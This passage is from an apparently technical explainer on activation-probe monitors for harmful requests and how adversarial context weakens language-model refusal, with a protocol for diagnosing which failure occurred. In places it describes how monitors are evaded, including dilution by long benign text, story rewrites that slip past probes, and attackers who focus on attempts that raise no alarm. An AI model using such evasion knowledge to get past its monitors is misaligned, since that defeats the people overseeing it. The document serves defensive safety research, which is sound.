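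Another option is to use the probe for clear cases and send uncertain ones to a language model. When about 8 percent of prompts were sent from the selected probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined error was lower than for either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Sending uncertain cases to a larger model doesn't solve dilution. The attention probe in the example gives the long attack a score of −0.97, almost the same as the −1 it would give a harmless text, so the attack would be classified as clearly harmless and never sent to the larger model.

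### Requiring several tokens to agree

Anthropic's probe also has to ignore isolated high scores, because it monitors answers as Claude writes them and a single alarm can block the rest. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average its scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. In use, they replace the window with a moving average:

new average = α × current token score + (1 − α) × old average

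An exponential moving average of the probe's token scores requires storing only one number between tokens. The weight on the newest score, α, determines how far one token can move the average. If the average is −1 and a stray token scores +8, the new average is +3.5 when α is 0.5 but −0.1 when α is 0.1. With the lower value, 20 consecutive harmful tokens scoring +8 each still raise the average from −1 to about 6.9.

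The moving-average probe in the Gemini comparison used an α of 0.5, following *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. This made the probe react strongly to single tokens, which may explain why it flagged 13.55 percent of long benign prompts. It also flagged 75.41 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A smaller α might have reduced both figures.

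Training a probe to score individual tokens is difficult when the labels cover whole exchanges. If an exchange starts harmlessly and ends with dangerous instructions, the label "harmful" applies to the harmless opening too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training error at each token t by

w_t = exp(z_t) / sum of exp(z) over all positions

where z_t is the window average at that token. Suppose 16 positions in a harmful exchange have a window average of +4 and 1,000 others have −4. The 16 positions receive 98 percent of the weight, so the label has little effect on the harmless text. On static jailbreak data, probes trained with both this weighting and the window average let fewer attacks through than probes trained with either alone.

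This weighting is also a softmax, so it would be diluted in very long training examples. With 900,000 harmless positions instead of 1,000, the harmful ones would receive only 5 percent of the weight, and most of the training signal would push the probe to score harmless text as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues cut the jailbreak data for these probe tests at 20,000 tokens, so the results don't show how the probe handles the lengths in the Gemini study.

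*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method meant to make probes depend on more than a few alarming words, because benign questions about biology often contain the same technical terms as dangerous ones. The method averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, and on benign exchanges it also penalises sharp score differences between suspicious windows. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it improved the detection rate by 35.55 percent relative to strong streaming baselines.

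Using eight windows offers less protection against a single extreme score than it seems to, because the windows overlap. Each token belongs to 16 windows. If one token scores +50 and its neighbours score −1, all 16 windows average about 2.2, and so do the top eight. Protection must therefore come partly from the penalty on uneven scores, or from the probe learning not to produce such extreme scores. The number of windows used stays at eight in longer texts, so benign text doesn't dilute the result, but the eight highest scores will tend to rise with length because there are more windows to choose from. The exchanges about chemical and biological weapons averaged only about 3,000 tokens, too short to show how serious this problem is.

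He and colleagues also found that probes worked better on the outputs of attention or feed-forward blocks than on the residual stream. Probes would show this advantage if some contributions cancelled or drowned out others in the residual stream, but the comparison measured overall accuracy and did not test for cancellation.

### A probe with memory

A fixed window forgets everything outside it, although a harmless-looking command can be harmful because of an instruction many messages earlier. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a detector with a learned memory, the Iris Cyber Probe. They built it at Reflection AI for the company's model Beam. It reads one layer, reduces each activation to 64 features and updates a memory of 128 numbers. The update has the form

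new memory = (1 − g) × old memory + g × new content

The probe uses the current token to compute a separate value of the gate g, between 0 and 1, for each number in memory. A moving average is the special case in which g never changes. A learned gate can stay nearly closed during irrelevant text and open when something important appears.

The probe's memory fades even when the gate is nearly closed. If g averages 0.001 on benign tokens, 37 percent of the old content remains after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 percent after 10,000. However, Beam's attention also brings earlier context into the activations the probe reads, so the probe doesn't rely on its memory alone.

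The training labels are also more precise. A language model divides each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. Another procedure works through a series of questions about the company's cyber policy to label each chunk, leaving it unlabelled if the answers are inconclusive. The training set has about a million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations, which have a median length of 18,600 tokens and a maximum of about 221,000. The probe uses a softmax weighting like Anthropic's, but only within each chunk, so the rest of the conversation can't dilute the chunk's score.

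Alfano and colleagues compared matching probes trained on chunk labels with probes trained on a single label per conversation. They measured detection at low false-alarm rates, on a scale where chance scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In one matched pair, the probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 at locating harmful requests, while the one trained on conversation labels scored 0.641. For judging whole conversations, conversation labels were slightly better, at 0.958 against 0.947. A conversation label shows that harm occurs somewhere, but it doesn't train the probe to lower its score after the harm has passed.

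The Iris probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful chunks when its thresholds were set to flag at most 5 percent of benign validation conversations. The table compares its test-set percentages with those of a probe that has no memory, an attention probe and a language model used as a text classifier, each with its own thresholds for flagging at most 1 or 5 percent of benign conversations.

| Detector | Harmful chunks detected, 1% setting | Harmful chunks detected, 5% setting | Harmful conversations detected, 5% setting |
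|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, with memory | 65.0 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| No memory | 50.3 | 83.3 | 92.7 |
| Attention | 43.4 | 88.4 | 93.0 |
| Kimi K3 as classifier | 27.7 | 72.7 | 92.6 |

The headline figure depends heavily on how many false alarms a developer accepts, since recall fell to 65.0 percent at the stricter setting. Memory mainly helped the probe locate harm within a conversation, and the probe without memory did almost as well at detecting whether a conversation contained any.

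The Iris probe also flagged 10.83 percent of benign chunks at the 5 percent setting. It flagged 21.0 percent of the benign chunks in conversations that contained harm elsewhere, compared with 0.80 percent in wholly benign conversations. The memory may keep the score high for too long. But the researchers inspected some of these chunks, and many appeared to be harmful and mislabelled.

Both the probes and the language-model classifiers became less accurate as more text preceded a chunk, though the Iris probe had the highest estimated score at every length. Fading memory is one possible cause. The later parts of a conversation may also contain subtler requests, and Alfano and colleagues caution that they can't attribute the decline to length alone. Only 29 test conversations in this comparison had a chunk with at least 128,000 tokens before it.

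The probe flagged only 0.56 percent of 3,217 benign coding sessions, even though one high-scoring token was enough to flag a session and the longest session had 1.02 million tokens. Its errors on such text must therefore be much rarer than the 1 in 100,000 in the worked example, or more concentrated in a few sessions. The false alarm rate was higher, at 6.93 percent, on benign conversations from Beam's own deployment.

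Makelov, Xu and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a different kind of probe in *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* (2026). Alfano and colleagues, comparing probe designs, describe it as an attention probe with a decay, trained on one label per turn. The decay reduces the weight of older tokens. If it multiplied each old weight by 0.999 at every new token, all earlier text together could never count for more than about 1,000 equally weighted tokens, which would limit how much benign text before an attack could dilute the attack's signal. Benign text after the attack would make that signal fade, to less than 1 percent of its original weight after 5,000 tokens, so the system would have to check the score continuously, not only at the end. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring,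 below a reviewer based on a language model.

### Attacks that change the token scores

Better pooling can't help when the harmful tokens themselves score low, which may be what happened when Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories. The selected probe missed 42.46 percent of the rewritten attacks. An automated grader checked that the resulting answers were harmful, so the rewriting had not simply removed the harm. The prompts were short, so hundreds of thousands of benign tokens can't explain the misses.

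Some evidence of harm survived in the activations. An attention probe modified to use maxima instead of a weighted average missed only 3.94 percent of the rewritten attacks. On other short prompts, it flagged 1.88 percent of ordinary benign requests and 17.45 percent of harmless security questions, so it was not flagging everything. But it was unusable on long inputs, where it flagged 43.97 percent of benign prompts. The probe may also have responded to the combination of fiction and security terms rather than to harm, so harmless stories about hacking would be a fairer control.

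Kramár and colleagues call these prompts adaptive, but the final set came from single attempts without feedback from the detector. In an earlier version, the attacking model had several turns and learned whether each attempt had succeeded, but this worked no better than the same number of separate first attempts. A more capable attacker could do better. Bailey and colleagues showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that probes can fail on inputs optimised to evade them.

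The published tests of the Iris probe did not include attackers who could adapt to it. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade had targeted Beam without the probe, and 1,282 of its 15,507 attacks had succeeded. The probe flagged 1,171 of the successful attacks before the answer began and 24 more during it. This reduced the share of attacks that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. But for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours that Shade had tried to elicit, at least one successful attack went unflagged. An attacker who learned which attempts triggered an alarm could concentrate on those that did not.

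Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's system against red-teamers who could adapt their attacks. The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to extract detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. One attack succeeded on more than five of the questions, and none succeeded on all eight. This is stronger evidence than a replay, but it is about the probe combined with the classifier that examines suspicious exchanges. The probe and classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did, so text that lowers the probe's score may leave the classifier's score high. But the classifier examines only the exchanges that the probe passes on, which were about 5.5 percent in a trial on real traffic.

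## How to measure which failure has occurred

Different failures can cause the same drop in a single measurement, so a developer needs to take several measurements on the same prompts. This requires access to the model's activations and a set of recorded attacks, but no new attacks. The developer first measures how the attack changed the safety feature, then alters the activations to test whether that change explains the behaviour.

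### Fixing the feature and its readout

The developer should use one set of prompts to choose a layer, a token position and a direction r of length one, such as the refusal direction, and keep all three fixed when testing attacks on another set. Otherwise, the developer could pick whichever layer happens to show the largest drop.

The harmful and harmless prompts used to find r should be as similar as possible except for the harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that separated malicious from benign prompts with over 98 percent accuracy. They then made the malicious prompts harmless but kept the phrasing, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37 percent of these prompts correctly. When GPT-4o rephrased some of the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent, so the probes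 had mostly learned the phrasing of requests in malicious datasets.

Sparse autoencoder features have the same problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier using these features identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6 percent accuracy. Using pairs of requests that share their wording, such as requests for steps to build a bomb and steps to make a cake, reduces this problem.

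The developer should also check that the model uses the direction. If it does, lowering the readout on plain requests should make the model comply, and raising it should make the model refuse. This check is needed because *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found that a larger gap between positive and negative examples did not predict better steering. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) notes that refusal can involve several directions, so the developer should repeat the measurements for each known one, and separately for harmfulness.

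### Matched prompts

Each harmful request appears alone, in neutral text and in the recorded adversarial context. A benign request with similar wording appears in the same three settings, which makes six prompts per pair. The neutral text should have as many tokens as the attack and leave the request in the same place. The difference between the request alone and in neutral text then shows the effect of length and position, while the difference between neutral and adversarial text shows the effect of content. (For long inputs, copies of the harmful passage provide another control for length.)

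The benign requests show how the context changes the readout when there is no harm to detect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) used a similar design for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Standard probes labelled more than 94 percent of ordinary prompts as tests when those prompts were in a benchmark format. Probes learned to tell the contexts apart when they were trained on data in which format and context varied independently.

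The set should include attacks that failed. Suppose the readout averages 10 but varies between requests, and the model complies whenever the readout is below 6. Even if an attack never changes the readout, every successful case will be below 6, which will look like a drop of more than 4 from the average. Comparing each request with its own neutral version avoids this mistake, and the failed attacks show whether a drop of the same size can occur without compliance. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, examined equal numbers of failures and successes where possible.

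### What to record

The developer records five things for every prompt:

- the raw readout r · h, where h is the activation;
- the length of h;
- each component's contribution to the readout, with its sign;
- how much attention the heads that normally write the feature give to the harmful words;
- whether the model refuses.

The internal measurements should cover several layers and the positions from the end of the request to the first tokens of the answer. The positive and negative contributions, including the contribution from the token's starting vector, add up to the readout.

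The table uses invented numbers to show what each failure would look like on its own. The baseline is the harmful request in neutral text.

| Case | Positive | Negative | Readout | Length | Readout ÷ length | Attention to harmful words | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +12 | −2 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 | 40% | Refuses |
| Cancellation | +12 | −11 | 1 | 39 | 0.03 | 40% | Complies |
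| Diversion | +3 | −2 | 1 | 39 | 0.03 | 10% | Complies |
| Dilution | +12 | −2 | 10 | 120 | 0.08 | 40% | Complies |
| Overshadowing | +12 | −2 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 | 40% | Complies |

Cosine similarity, the readout divided by the activation vector's length, falls in dilution, cancellation and diversion, so it can't identify which of the three occurred. The raw readout separates dilution from the other two, but only the signed contributions separate cancellation from diversion. Overshadowing matches the baseline on every measure except behaviour, so establishing it requires an intervention.

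The dilution row describes a safety feature that makes up a smaller share of an activation vector with a larger norm. If the context dilutes attention instead, the measurements will resemble those for diversion, but neutral text of the same length will also produce them. If the model doesn't recognise the harm at all, the positive contributions will be low even when the request appears alone.

A single head's total can also hide cancellation, so the developer should split each head's output by source token.

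The benign requests provide a second way to tell cancellation from diversion. Suppose the matched benign request has contributions of +2 and −2 in neutral text, for a readout of 0. If the adversarial context causes cancellation by subtracting 9 from both readouts, the benign readout falls to −9 and the harmful one to 1, so the gap between them is still 10. If it instead causes diversion by cutting the positive contributions to a quarter, the readouts are −1.5 and 1, and the gap shrinks to 2.5.

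In the role-play experiments of Chowdhury and colleagues, most of the gap between harmful and harmless requests disappeared at the tokens that open the answer. Subtracting the same amount from both kinds of request would have left the gap unchanged, so cancellation could explain the result only if the opposing contributions were larger for harmful requests.

### Testing for saturation

A developer can detect saturation by adding evidence of harm step by step and plotting the score. In a hypothetical example, each harmful sentence adds 2 to a probe's raw total, and the adversarial context subtracts 12.

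| Harmful sentences added | Raw total, neutral text | Score, neutral text | Raw total, adversarial context | Score, adversarial context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | −16 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.12 | −14 | 0.0000008 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −12 | 0.000006 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.88 | −10 | 0.00005 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 | −8 | 0.0003 |

The score rises in neutral text but stays flat in the adversarial context, while the raw total rises equally in both, so the sigmoid is flattening the score. If the raw total were also flat in the adversarial context, the model or the probe would have lost the evidence before the sigmoid. The neutral-text curve is needed for comparison because a score that never responds to harm would also be flat.

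Measures of behaviour can also saturate. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a token's logit (its raw score) can raise its probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. They generally prefer to measure the difference between two logits. For refusal, this could be the logit of a word that usually opens a refusal minus the logit of one that opens a compliant answer. Yeo and colleagues caution that a single token is only a proxy for refusal, so the developer should also judge complete answers.

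### Restoring and removing signals

Activation patching tests whether activations cause a behavior by copying them from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Copying activations from a run where the model refuses into one where it complies tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore refusal. Copying from the complying run into the refusing run tests whether the replaced activations were necessary for refusal.

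The developer can also set the readout to its baseline value of 10 and leave the rest of the activation alone:

new h = h + (10 − r · h) r

The next table shows what the model should do after each change if only one failure has occurred.

| Change during the attack | Cancellation | Diversion | Dilution | Overshadowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the readout to 10 | Refuses | Refuses | Complies | Complies |
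| Return the negative contributions to −2 | Refuses | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Restore attention to the harmful words | Complies | Refuses | Complies | Complies |
| Shrink the rest of the activation to its usual length | Complies | Complies | Refuses | Complies |

Overshadowing requires a fifth test. Weakening the suspected competing feature should restore refusal while the safety readout stays at 10.

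These predictions can fail when refusal depends on a combination of signals. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to illustrate this. If refusal requires two signals and an attack has removed both, restoring only one has no effect. If either signal is enough for refusal, removing only one has no effect. Developers should patch in both directions and change several components together, especially since Prakash and colleagues found signs of backup refusal features.

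A competitor might subtract from the readout directly, or it might disrupt the heads that write the safety feature. Path patching can separate these routes because it lets a change reach only one chosen component. Ordinary patching changes everything that follows, so the effect it measures could come from either route.

Patching one component at a time also can't generally show how it interacts with another, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain. Let A be the heads that detect harm, and let B be a component that opposes refusal. The developer gives each either its output from the attack (A, B) or a replacement (A′, B′), and measures a refusal score y in all four combinations:

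interaction = [y(A′, B′) − y(A′, B)] − [y(A, B′) − y(A, B)]

If replacing B raises the score by 9 when A is unchanged but by only 1 when A is replaced, the interaction is −8, and no single number describes B's effect. Kadu and colleagues ran this kind of test on two linked attention heads in GPT-2 small that help complete sentences with the right name. Changing the first head altered the second head's effect by a median of only 2.62 percent of its typical size. Interactions can therefore be small, but they may not be for refusal.

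Patching every component separately takes a lot of compute in a large model, so attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, as if the model were linear. Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the error comes from nonlinear responses in later layers. They estimate the ratio of this error to each component's predicted effect and recompute only the effects with a high ratio. For a claim about cancellation, it would be safer to patch the few most important components directly.

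### Unnatural activations

An intervention can restore refusal by a route that the model never uses on real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the shift doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate hidden pathways.

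In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models that were silent on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Switching these pathways off showed which interventions had succeeded because of them. Simple measures of how far an altered activation was from natural ones did not reliably identify these cases. A better test kept later neurons within the ranges seen in natural runs and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared, but it often missed pathways that used normal activity in unusual combinations.

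In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30 percent for one type of optimised intervention on a grammar task. Copying activations from recorded runs is therefore safer than searching for a vector that produces refusal, though a copied activation can still be inconsistent with its new context.

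### Random-direction controls

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that steering a model in random directions can weaken refusal, raising harmful compliance from 0 to between 1 and 13 percent. So if a model complies after being steered along a "fiction" feature, that doesn't show that fiction suppresses refusal. The developer has to compare the result with equally strong steering in other directions.

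The effect of pushing an activation along a direction can depend on the strength of the push. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), three random directions had no effect when the push was smaller than the activation's own length, but one of them partly broke refusal when the push was larger.

A model is more sensitive to some directions than others, so two directions of equal length can disrupt it by different amounts. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore also matched directions by how much they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. The learned directions shifted the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all the controls produced shifts near zero.

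The result also depends on how the random directions are generated. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a direction that makes a model less sycophantic against 320 directions drawn from the whole activation space. These barely overlapped with the learned direction, and none had as large an effect. It also tested 320 controls built from the same pairs of examples as the learned direction, with the labels in each pair swapped at random. Four of these had a larger effect, but they were close copies of the learned direction, with cosines above 0.8. Unrelated directions are therefore a weak test, but some controls built from the same data contain the signal being tested, so developers should report each control's cosine with the learned direction.

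Directions for unrelated concepts are another useful comparison. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi steered Gemma 3 27B with emotion directions in a blackmail scenario. The effect looked less specific to emotion when they compared it with the effect of steering with directions for cats, weather, sports and geography. A developer testing whether a fiction direction suppresses refusal could likewise compare its effect with that of directions for cooking or travel.

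Controls should act on the same layers as the intervention. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), switching off sparse autoencoder features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B seemed to break refusal more efficiently than steering all layers with the refusal direction. But steering only that layer with the refusal direction was more efficient than switching off the features.

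Tests that restore refusal need a control with benign requests. Suppose removing a competitor makes the model refuse a harmful request in an adversarial context. If the same removal also makes the model refuse a request for a cake recipe in that context, the removal may cause refusals regardless of the request.

### Missing and fragile features

Sparse autoencoders can identify the competing features, but some of the safety signal could be in the reconstruction error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of this error, so it is not just random noise. The developer should project the reconstruction error onto r and list the result alongside the named features. If named features account for −3 of a −9 change along r and the reconstruction error accounts for −6, most of the opposition is unidentified.

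A feature can also switch off in a sparse autoencoder while the model keeps the information it represents. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for single-token changes that would switch off chosen features. In Gemma 2 9B, they succeeded for about 90 percent of the strongly active features they targeted. Yet when they used a linear probe on the model's activations to detect the original concept, such as whether a prompt was harmful, the probe's miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. Swapping a word for a synonym never switched off a targeted feature, but it replaced about 30 percent of the most active features with others.

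The probe's success doesn't prove that the model still recognised the harm, because changing one token leaves most of the phrasing intact, and Wang and colleagues showed that probes can rely on phrasing. These attacks also targeted the autoencoder rather than refusal. It is safest to treat an autoencoder feature falling to zero as weak evidence of suppression unless the raw readout and its signed contributions show the same loss.

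### Components that compensate

When a researcher disables one component of a model, others can compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) after disabling attention layers during factual recall. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70 percent of the lost effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect compensation for many individual heads in later layers.

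Later components can hide a real case of cancellation by offsetting the change made in the test. In the invented example, changing the opposing contributions from −11 to −2 should raise the readout from 1 to 10. If later components offset 70 percent of this increase, the readout reaches only 3.7 and the model may still comply. The developer should therefore run the test twice, first holding the other components at their recorded outputs and then letting them respond.

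Some components also oppose others during a model's normal operation. McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward blocks tend to lower the score of the most likely next token. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two heads that normally oppose the right answer accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair after researchers disabled the heads promoting that answer. Negative contributions can therefore grow or shrink in response to positive ones. Opposition is evidence of an attack's effect only if it exceeds the level found in neutral text. Heimersheim and Nanda describe accounting for negative components as an unsolved problem.

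### Judging the answers

Mislabelling the model's behaviour can undermine every comparison. Yeo and colleagues found that the absence of phrases such as "I cannot help you" doesn't reliably show that a jailbreak succeeded, and that the guard model Llama Guard often gave incoherent answers a low risk score. Luo and colleagues found the opposite error when studying sparse features: strong interventions produced incoherent text that a version of the same guard labelled unsafe. They count a jailbreak only if the answer is unsafe and coherent, and they check it with a second judge. In Gemma 2 2B, the second judge did not confirm most of the apparent jailbreaks.

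Detectors should also be tested on attacks that led to harmful answers. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) measures how often a probe raises an alarm on these attacks. Without this figure, a developer could credit the probe for catching attacks that the model had refused anyway. Alarm rates on failed attacks and on benign requests in the same template show whether the probe reacts to harm or to the template.

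### What would refute a claim of cancellation

A claim that adversarial context cancelled a safety feature makes specific predictions about the harmful request in neutral and adversarial text. Any of these results would count against it:

- The raw readout does not fall, even if the cosine does. Dilution or overshadowing is then more likely.
- The readout falls because the positive contributions shrink, and splitting them by source token reveals no hidden opposition. This points to diversion or a failure to recognise the harm.
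- Neutral text of the same length adds just as much opposition, so the attacker's wording is not responsible.
- The model still complies after the developer returns the opposing contributions to their usual level and holds everything else that feeds the readout fixed. This restores the readout by simple arithmetic, so the feature was cancelled but its loss does not explain the compliance.
- Removing equally strong contributions from unrelated features restores refusal just as often.

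A real attack may both weaken detection and add opposition. If the positive contributions fall from 12 to 7 and the negative ones go from −2 to −6, the readout drops by 9, from 10 to 1. Weaker detection accounts for 5 of that drop and new opposition for 4. The developer should report both figures, and should decide before the test what share of the drop must come from opposition for the failure to count as cancellation.
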